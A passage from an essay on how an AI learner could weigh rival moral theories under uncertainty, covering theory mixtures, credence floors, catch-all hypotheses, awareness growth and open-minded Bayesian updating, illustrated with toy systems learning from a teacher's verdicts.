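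The theories in a mixture may contribute little to its accuracy, as System A shows. System A's best fixed mixture, 60% R and 40% U, has a divergence of 0.355 and always favours "not permissible", just as R does. With case-dependent weights, it can avoid all mistakes by favouring R on HARM and BURDEN and U on TRANSFER. But because U permits all three acts and R forbids all three, such weights could match any set of verdicts. The weights would only record what the teacher usually says, and any two theories that always disagreed would work as well.

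Neither kind of weights helps System B, even though its theory E was wrong less often than System A's R. U and E both give "not permissible" a probability of 10% in HARM cases, so every weighted average of them does too. Yao says that the benefit of stacking depends only on the span of the list, meaning the range of predictions its members can produce in combination. If the last man's act is permissible under U, R and E, it is also permissible under every mixture of them.

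### Adjusting moral credences to the context

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) propose something similar for moral theories. They think an AI system's credences should depend on features of its situation, such as how much time it has to calculate consequences. The system multiplies its credence in each theory by a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

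Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in the right-hand room or a stock of insulin in the left-hand room that could keep many diabetics alive. It starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot can't reliably estimate in time, so it multiplies utilitarianism's credence by 0.1 when judging the left-hand room. After rescaling so that the two credences sum to 100%, utilitarianism has 13% and deontology 87%. For the right-hand room, the robot keeps its original credences.

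The proposal resembles hierarchical stacking in form, but someone has to choose the multipliers, whereas stacking learns its weights from how well each theory has predicted. The adjustment also doesn't change the decision in this example. Utilitarianism assigns a value of 1 to saving the insulin and 0 to saving the patient, while deontology assigns them 0 and 3. Under the original credences, saving the patient already has the higher expected value, 1.2 compared with 0.6.

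The adjusted credences can also differ between two options in the same choice. Szabo and Modgil show that the robot may then reject an option that all its theories rank highest. In their second example, act utilitarianism values the left-hand room at 1 and the right-hand room at 0, and a rule-based version of utilitarianism values them at 4 and 3. The left-hand room is better on both theories, but after the adjustment the right-hand room scores higher, at 2.61 to 2.2. Szabo and Modgil accept this result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Weights that depend only on the type of case avoid the problem within a single choice, because they are the same for every option.

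### Combining what the theories value

All the mixtures so far, apart from the robot's, combine predictions. Expected choiceworthiness combines valuations, and this can make fixed weights more useful.

Suppose that in a HARM case, R values refusing to injure someone 10 units more than injuring them, while E values injuring them 1 unit more than refusing. In a TRANSFER case, R values refusing only 1 unit more than making the transfer, while E values making the transfer 10 units more than refusing. A learner with equal credence in R and E will refuse to injure people, carry out transfers and reject BURDEN, as both theories do. These are the true verdicts in all three types of case, and the learner would reach them with any credence in R between 1/11 and 10/11.

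Bayes' rule doesn't keep the credences in that range. If the learner starts evenly divided between R and E, its credence in R falls below 1/11 as soon as E is two answers ahead, and the learner starts injuring people. To benefit from the combination, it needs a way to keep enough credence in both theories.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the learner's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do. If R's delegates care most about injury and E's about poverty, they can trade votes and arrive at the same policy as the weighted sum. But if the learner keeps updating its credences on the teacher's answers, R soon has no delegates.

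Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, argue that any rational combination must be linear. They use a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved for groups of people. Suppose that each theory, and the decision-maker too, ranks gambles in the way expected-utility theory requires. Suppose also that whenever every theory ranks one gamble at least as high as another, so does the decision-maker. The decision-maker must then act as if it were maximising

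U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the theories' valuations and none of the weights c₁ to cₙ is negative.

The same weights have to cover all the decision-maker's choices. Hänni and Popper use this to criticise a form of bargaining that handles each decision separately. Suppose there are two decisions, and one theory implies that only the first matters much, while another implies that only the second does. With equal credences, separate bargaining amounts to tossing a coin for each decision, although both theories would rank this below following the first theory on the first decision and the second theory on the second.

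This is also an objection to case-dependent weights, but it leads to an odd result in the running example if the stakes are exchanged. Suppose R assigns a loss of 1 to injuring someone and 10 to carrying out a transfer, while E assigns a loss of 10 to refusing to injure and 1 to refusing a transfer. Over one case of each type, the true verdicts have a loss of 10 under each theory, and the opposite verdicts have a loss of only 1 under each. Both theories therefore rank the opposite policy higher, and no fixed weights on their valuations will produce the true policy. Deferring to unanimous theories is much less attractive when they may all be false.

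Hänni and Popper also consider a decision-maker that learns from moral intuitions. They adapt a result by Desai, Critch and Russell to show that each theory's weight must be multiplied by the probability of the intuitions so far under that theory. Bayesian updating gives the same weights, so the weight in their combination concentrates on one theory, as it does with averaging.

They add that correlations between intuitions could slow the collapse. Someone whose intuition says it is wrong to eat meat at dinner will probably have the same intuition about eating it as a late-night snack. If a theory that permits eating meat is true, one underlying error can explain both intuitions, so the theory shouldn't lose credence twice.

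If R includes a 10% chance that the teacher is biased against the rich and misjudges 90% of TRANSFER cases, then by the same argument as for the log-loss guarantee, R's total loss compared with the true process is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, however many TRANSFER cases there are. If E includes a 10% chance of a matching bias about injury, its loss has the same limit. The odds between R and E end up at their prior value, and a learner that started evenly divided can go on giving the true verdicts under the original stakes, but it can no longer use the teacher's answers to learn which of the two theories is better.

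Designers could also fix the credence in each theory themselves, for example by training a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, with one reward function per theory. In simple environments, this can curb the extreme behaviour that comes from committing to one theory. But the designers need a principled way to trade off rewards that may not share a scale, and an agent with fixed credences learns nothing about which theory is right.

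### A floor under each credence

A less drastic option is to let credences move but never fall below some minimum. With a minimum of 10% on R and the rest on E, the learner in the example with the original stakes would keep refusing to injure people, since 10% is just above 1/11. Its predictions would also improve, with the divergence under mix 1 falling from 0.527 for E alone to 0.381 for the mixture.

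The objection is that a floor makes some errors permanent. When someone chooses repeatedly among options and learns from the results, a floor on the chance of picking a bad option means they keep picking it, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of choices. Likewise, if theory E were true, the 10% floor would add 0.0175 nats of loss per case forever. Over a million cases that is 17,500 nats, whereas without a floor the total could not exceed ln(1/prior).

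High stakes make the problem worse. Suppose a false theory has a floor of 1% and assigns a harmless act a value of −1,000, while the other theories assign it +5. The act's expected choiceworthiness is at most 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ −5, so the learner will never perform it, whatever the evidence shows. Someone also has to choose the floor and decide which theories get one. With 100 theories on the list, no common floor can be higher than 1%.

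A defender of floors can answer that the floor is only for judging how bad mistakes would be, not for making decisions. An AI system that is nearly certain of E could then still report that its policy would be terrible if R were right. That avoids the permanent errors in action, but the system would keep injuring people in HARM cases until somebody reads the report and steps in.

### Verdicts without reasons

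Even a mixture that always gives the right verdict may lack a moral theory's account of the reasons for it. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List distinguish a theory's verdicts from its reasons, meaning which features of the options matter and how.

The learner that follows R about HARM and E about TRANSFER agrees with the true theory in every case, but it can't give a consistent explanation. R forbids injuring people because it forbids taking what belongs to them, including their bodies. That reason would also forbid taking a rich person's surplus, which the learner permits. If the learner justifies the taking by citing the needs of others, as E does, it has to explain why those needs don't also justify injuring one person to spare several. The true theory explains why, but the learner has only a rule for switching between R and E.

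Szabo and Modgil make the related complaint that research on moral uncertainty in general represents theories "thinly", as utility functions or rankings, and leaves out how and why each theory reaches its evaluations. Hänni and Popper state explicitly that their theorem concerns only the verdicts of a decision procedure, not how it works inside.

One reply is that verdicts alone may be enough to guide action. People learn that cruelty is wrong long before they have a theory of why, and many never have one. For someone at risk of being injured, it matters much more that the learner refuses than that it refuses for the right reason. It may even be a mistake to demand a single explanation if, as pluralists such as W. D. Ross hold, there are several basic duties and no formula for ranking them. The learner's rule for switching between theories might then roughly describe which duty usually takes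 priority in which circumstances.

This reply works best for familiar types of case. Suppose the learner must decide whether the state may take blood from healthy people against their will to save patients who would otherwise die. The procedure breaks the skin, so it resembles HARM, but it also takes something the donors can easily spare to meet a severe need, so it resembles TRANSFER. R forbids it and E permits it, so the verdict depends on the weights, and the learner has none for cases like this. The true theory could settle the question if it explained what makes injury wrong, because the learner could then check whether that explanation applies to drawing blood. Without the explanation, the learner can only ask the teacher.

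## Reserving credence for theories nobody has thought of

Reweighting U and E will never lead System B to forbid the act in HARM cases, because both theories permit it. System B needs another theory. If it suspects this before it has found one, it can reserve some credence for "none of the above", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, find the idea in a 1970 paper by Abner Shimony, who saw it as a way for scientists to keep an open mind. John Earman later described new theories as "shaven off" the catch-all. Each new theory gets its prior from the catch-all's credence, and the older theories keep theirs.

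Applying Bayes' rule requires a prior and a likelihood for every hypothesis, but the catch-all, the hypothesis that the true theory is one nobody has listed, has no obvious value for either. Its prior is the probability that the true theory is unlisted, and its likelihood is the probability that, if so, the teacher will call a given act permissible. Shimony advised against assigning any number to the prior. Earman worried that the reserve would shrink as new theories drew on it, so that later theories would start with too little credence to compete.

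The moral errors of past generations are a reason to assign a large prior to theories nobody has thought of. But over many cases, the prior matters much less than the likelihood.

### A catch-all that tosses a coin

A learner with no idea what an unknown theory would imply might give each answer a probability of one half. This catch-all then makes the same predictions as the vague theory V, so its divergence is 0.368 nats per case under any mix.

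Suppose a learner starts with 33% credence in each of U, R and E and 1% in the catch-all, and assumes 10% noise for the three theories. Under mix 1, E has the lowest divergence of the three theories, at 0.527 nats, but the catch-all's is lower still. After 100 typical cases, the learner favours the catch-all over E by about 250,000 to one. Under mix 2, E's divergence is 0.176 nats, and after 100 typical cases the learner favours E over the catch-all by about 7 billion to one.

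The true theory is missing from the list under both mixes, so the catch-all is true under both. The learner believes it under mix 1 but wrongly abandons it under mix 2. E still gives the wrong verdict in every HARM case under mix 2, but these cases are too rare to make its overall record worse than a coin flip's.

The switch happens at a 21% error rate, as it does for V, so a theory that gets one case in five wrong would still beat the catch-all. Low credence in this catch-all is therefore very weak evidence that the list contains the true theory.

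The coin-tossing catch-all becomes useless if the learner estimates each theory's noise rate. A theory with 50% noise makes the same predictions as the catch-all, so a theory with an adjustable rate can't end up further from the truth than the catch-all. Suppose a learner starts with equal credence in E and the catch-all, and treats every noise rate from 0% to 50% as equally likely. Under mix 1, it favours E by about 43 to one after 100 typical cases.

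A better catch-all would learn from the answers as well. It could assume only that the teacher says "not permissible" at some fixed rate for each type of case, and treat every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at the start. If this catch-all and E with 10% noise have equal priors, the catch-all is ahead by about 2 × 10^20 to one after 100 typical cases of mix 1, and by about 200,000 to one after 100 of mix 2. If E were true, E would be ahead, as it should be, by about 450 to one after 100 typical cases of mix 1.

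Like the predictive check, this version works only if the learner sorts the cases by the right features. It also gets the most credence if E is true but the teacher is biased about injury. And it gives no guidance on a new type of case, because it only records how the teacher has answered the old ones.

### Coming to think of a theory

The learner can't replace the catch-all with something more useful until somebody thinks of the missing theory. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson study limited awareness, the condition of not knowing all the relevant possibilities. They count someone as aware of a possibility if they could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Someone can therefore be unaware of a possibility because they lack the concepts for it or because it slipped their mind. When Iceland built its first hydropower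 plant in 1904, the decision-makers could have chosen imported coal instead. They arguably made the right choice, but without considering one of the best reasons for it, the effect on the climate.

A person's awareness grows when they think of a new possibility. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can often predict that this will happen, even though nobody can predict which possibility they will think of next. For example, anyone planning to cool the planet by managing solar radiation should expect consequences that nobody has thought of yet.

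A person's awareness can grow in two ways. In an expansion, they add a possibility that is incompatible with the old ones, as System B would if it thought of the true theory. In a refinement, they divide an old possibility into finer ones, for instance by distinguishing injuries inflicted by hand from those inflicted by remote control.

Conditionalisation covers neither kind. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for these cases in 2013 and named it reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are incompatible claims that the learner already considered, and P⁺ stands for its credences after its awareness has grown, then

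P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose System A, whose odds on R over U are 2 × 10^15 to one, hears of E for the first time. Under this rule, it moves some credence from both R and U to E and keeps the odds between R and U the same. The rule is attractive because it changes no more than it has to, and hearing of a third theory doesn't seem to be a reason to change the comparison between the first two.

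Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that becoming aware of a new possibility should sometimes change how likely you think the old ones are relative to each other. In their example, your partner has told you she is working late, but you see her going into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. The affair now seems less likely relative to the friendship, and this change seems rational even though you have only become aware of a new possibility.

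A defender of the rule could say that you first think of the party and keep the old odds, and then revise them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens in between to justify the revision. A defender could also say that "they are having an affair" expresses a different claim once you know about the party, so the rule never applied. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc.

They allow that the rule may be defensible for sets of mutually exclusive theories, which is how most of its supporters use it. That covers U, R and E, which are mutually exclusive, and thinking of the true theory doesn't change the probability that any of them gives to the teacher's answers.

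The odds on a verdict, however, can change when the learner thinks of a new theory. A learner that is evenly divided between U and R is also evenly divided about whether the act in a TRANSFER case is permissible. If it then thinks of the true theory and gives all three equal credence, the odds become two to one in favour of permissibility. Steele and Stefánsson state the rule so that it excludes pairs like "permissible" and "not permissible", in which one claim negates the other. The credences in such a pair always add up to 1, so if their ratio were fixed, neither could change when awareness grows.

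### Whether "something else" can have a probability

Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a learner can make sense of a catch-all. To understand "none of the above", the learner would seem to need some grasp of all the possibilities, and by assumption it can't describe some of them. They prefer a model with no catch-all, in which the learner replaces its whole set of possibilities whenever its awareness grows.

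The more common objection is that we have no basis for giving the catch-all a probability, because we don't know what it amounts to and so can't tell how it relates to the evidence. De Canson (2024) rejects this inference in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. Someone given a wrapped book might have thought of novels and poetry collections but never heard of short stories. If they know the giver loves experimental literature, they have good reason to think the book is neither. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many successful theories later failed can be confident that the true theory is one nobody has written down.

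de Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as obscure. A layperson who hears that the candidates in fundamental physics are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand neither of them any better than "something else". If obscurity ruled out credences, it would rule out a great many that Bayesians are happy to use.

These examples are persuasive about the prior but don't help much with the likelihood. A recipient who knows the giver's taste can judge that "something else" is probable, but can't judge from that how likely the first page is to rhyme. Similarly, the history of moral error might justify 90% credence in System B's catch-all, but that wouldn't settle how probable it is, on some unknown theory, that the teacher rejects the act in a HARM case.

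The two sides also disagree less than it first appears. Steele and Stefánsson concede that people have credences in many claims they can't spell out, but they object to a model that requires every rational person to have a catch-all. De Canson notes that Steele and Stefánsson's book considers a "subjective" catch-all for people who expect their awareness to grow.

Anyone who does moral philosophy should probably expect that. Vallinder argues that a Bayesian account of moral learning can accommodate Rawls's reflective equilibrium only if it allows awareness growth. Suppose, for example, that System B accepts the teacher's judgment that the act in HARM cases is wrong. Conditionalising only shifts its credence between U and E, neither of which fits that judgment. A person seeking reflective equilibrium would look for a new principle that combines E's concern for the worst-off with a ban on injuring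 people.

Vallinder accepts an awkward consequence of this. The norms of rationality restrict awareness growth much less than they restrict conditionalisation, so they restrict people who seek reflective equilibrium less than people who only conditionalise. Two people seeking reflective equilibrium could start with the same credences, hear the same judgments and end up with very different credences because they thought of different principles, without either being irrational.

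### Carving a theory out of the catch-all

Wenmackers and Romeijn give a procedure for adding new theories, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. The version they recommend has four steps:

1. Give the listed theories priors that add up to 1, on the supposition that one of them is true. Give the catch-all a prior τ without saying how large it is. Each theory's unconditional prior is then its listed prior multiplied by 1 − τ.
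2. Update the listed theories by Bayes' rule, still on that supposition. The unknown prior and likelihood of the catch-all cancel out of the odds between any two listed theories.
3. When somebody proposes a new theory, take its prior p out of the catch-all, which leaves τ − p for whatever remains unlisted.
4. Calculate the probability that the new theory gives to all the evidence so far, and use it to recalculate the posteriors. The odds between the old theories don't change.

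In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which favours the careless kitchen by 3.2 million to one. But even a careless kitchen would produce this result only about three times in 10,000. The inspector then wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, in which case all five tests were bound to be positive. If she gives the three hypotheses equal priors, the same five results make contamination 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

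System B can do the same after 100 typical cases of mix 1. The teacher agrees with E in 66 of them and with the true theory in 90. If System B then adds the true theory to its candidates with the same prior as E, the teacher's earlier answers favour it over E by 9^24, or about 8 × 10^22, to one. Even with a prior a million times smaller than E's, the true theory would immediately receive almost all the credence.

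The inspector's new hypothesis is about her instrument, and the kitchen may be fine. For System B, the corresponding hypothesis would be that the teacher has a bias about injury. That hypothesis can fit the old answers as well as the true theory does.

Wenmackers and Romeijn also describe a simpler version in which the catch-all has no prior and the learner chooses a new theory's posterior directly. They think this allows too much freedom, because the old evidence may have no influence on the choice. They answer Earman's worry about the reserve running out by saying that τ has no definite value, so we can imagine it as close to 1 as we like. They accept the drawback that the learner never has an unconditional credence in any theory, only credences conditional on the truth being already listed. The procedure also doesn't specify when the learner should start looking for a new theory, though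 it would be a good reason to start if the evidence were very unlikely under every listed theory.

### False theories fitted to old answers

Even after somebody has thought of the true theory and System B has added it, the trouble may not be over. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) investigated mathematically whether an open-minded learner's predictions of the next observation must converge to the true probabilities after the true hypothesis joins the list.

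Once someone has proposed the true theory, the learner's credences must converge on it if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, because from then on the learner is an ordinary Bayesian with the truth on a fixed list. But nobody can tell the people proposing hypotheses that they have found the true one. If they keep proposing false ones, the learner may never converge.

The learner can fail if the reserve has no definite size, because it can then give every new theory a large share of its credence, and the new theories' bad predictions will keep distorting its own. Sterkenburg and de Heide therefore give the reserve a fixed size, which the combined priors of all the new theories can't exceed, but they prove that the learner can still fail.

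In their counterexample, a fair coin produces the data, and the learner already lists the hypothesis that the coin is fair. From time to time someone proposes a new hypothesis that gives probability 1 to exactly the tosses so far and then makes a biased prediction about the next one. The first new hypothesis gets half the reserve as its prior, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The probability that the true hypothesis gives to the tosses so far halves with every toss, so a new hypothesis can overcome any prior, however small, if it is proposed late enough. If the reserve is 50%, the tenth new hypothesis has a prior of only 1 in 2,048. It still gets most of the credence if it is proposed about a dozen tosses after the ninth hypothesis, and the learner then more or less adopts its biased prediction.

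In a moral version, the true theory is on System B's list, and the teacher has departed from it in ten of 100 typical cases. Someone then proposes an amended theory that adds exceptions for exactly those ten cases and allows for no error in any of the 100. The amended theory gives the record a probability of 1, about 10^14 times its probability under the true theory. Even with a prior a billion times smaller, the odds still favor the amended theory by about 100,000 to one.

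Suppose the amended theory also permits injuring people from now on, and assumes 10% noise in future answers. System B will go back to injuring people until the teacher's answers refute the amendment. This takes about seven more HARM cases on average, and someone may have proposed another amendment by then.

Grünwald and Langford's lucky classifiers did similar damage, but they were on the list from the start, and the learner's model of the noise was wrong. Here the true theory has exactly the right likelihood and keeps the prior it received. An ordinary Bayesian with a fixed list would be safe, because each theory on it is tested on answers that haven't arrived yet, and a theory full of arbitrary exceptions would almost certainly fail. A theory written after the answers arrive hasn't been tested on them in this way.

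Sterkenburg and de Heide repair the procedure by changing how it treats old evidence. When a new theory is added, the learner assigns it the probability that the learner itself gave to the past record, rather than the probability the theory gives to that record. The learner's own probability for the record is the product of all its predictions at the time. A new theory's posterior on arrival therefore equals its prior, and only later answers can raise or lower it. Sterkenburg and de Heide call a learner that follows this rule forward-looking.

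The rule works because it treats a new theory as if it had always been on the list and had made the same predictions as the learner until it was added. The list is then effectively fixed, so the guarantee for Bayesian averaging applies. If the true theory joins the list with a prior of p, the learner's total log loss from then on exceeds the true theory's by at most ln(1/p), however many false theories join later. So the learner can't keep predicting worse than the true theory by a fixed margin forever.

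Sterkenburg and de Heide prove convergence only for predictions of the next observation. They conjecture, but don't prove, that it also holds for predictions about the whole future. They also don't address when a learner should accept a proposed theory. In practice, people look for new theories when the old ones fit badly, which would keep out many false theories.

### What the repair costs in ethics

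Moral philosophers usually judge a new theory by what it implies about familiar cases. A forward-looking learner gives the theory no credit for those implications. When System B formulates the true theory, the 27 HARM answers that contradicted E do not raise its credence in that theory, although they may have led System B to formulate it.

If the teacher is still available, the loss is small. Suppose the true theory enters with 1% credence and E has nearly all the rest. One new "not permissible" answer in a HARM case raises credence in the true theory to about 8%, and a second raises it to 45%. With the values in the earlier example, System B stops injuring people once its credence that injury is wrong exceeds one in six, so two answers are enough. Under mix 1, it takes about seven questions to get two HARM cases. Even if the true theory started at one in a million, six such answers in a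 row would be enough.

Fresh answers are harder to get about old cases. Philosophers have discussed the runaway trolley for decades, and asking people about it again mostly yields the answers they gave before. A forward-looking learner that already knew what the teacher thought of the last man case would give Routley's environmental ethic no credit for condemning the man. We can always invent new cases, but they tend to be variations on the old ones, so the answers aren't independent evidence. A teacher who has heard of the new theory may also let it influence their judgments about the new cases.

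The rule also treats very different theories alike. The true theory accounts for 27 contradictions of E with a single principle against injuring people. The amended theory needs ten separate exceptions to account for ten stray answers. The rule gives neither theory credit for accounting for past answers, though most people would say that only the first has explained something.

A learner could keep the old evidence and give lower priors to theories with exceptions. Suppose the learner gives the true theory as much prior credence as all its amended versions combined. The learner divides the amended versions' share equally among the possible numbers of exceptions, from 1 to 100, and then equally among the versions with each number. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten exceptions from 100 cases, so the version that fits the teacher's answers perfectly has a very small prior. After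 the teacher's answers, the true theory is still about 13 times as probable as that version.

In the coin example, each newcomer gets a smaller prior than the last, but its prior doesn't depend on how much data it has to fit, so waiting longer always helps it. In the moral case, a longer record would usually require more exceptions, and each exception lowers the prior. But the learner has to decide what counts as one exception. A ban on injuring people is itself an exception to E, and it looks simple only because we have a short word for injury and think of injuries as belonging together. A learner without that concept would have to list the HARM cases one by one.

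Earman raised a different objection to using old evidence. People usually devise a theory in response to the evidence, and probably choose its prior with that evidence in mind, so calculating a likelihood from the same evidence would count it twice. The objection applies to the true theory as much as to the amended one if System B found the true theory by studying the HARM answers.

Hiding part of the record from whoever proposes the theories would avoid the double counting. If the proposer has seen only half of the teacher's 100 answers, the learner can count the other half in full. In 50 typical cases of mix 1, the teacher agrees with the true theory 45 times and with E 33 times, so the hidden answers alone favour the true theory by 9^12, or about 280 billion to one. Each hidden set works only for theories proposed before anyone saw it, so testing new theories indefinitely would require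 an endless supply of new answers. System B could hide some answers from the process that generates its theories. Human philosophers would find this much harder, because they grew up with most of the judgments that their theories have to explain.
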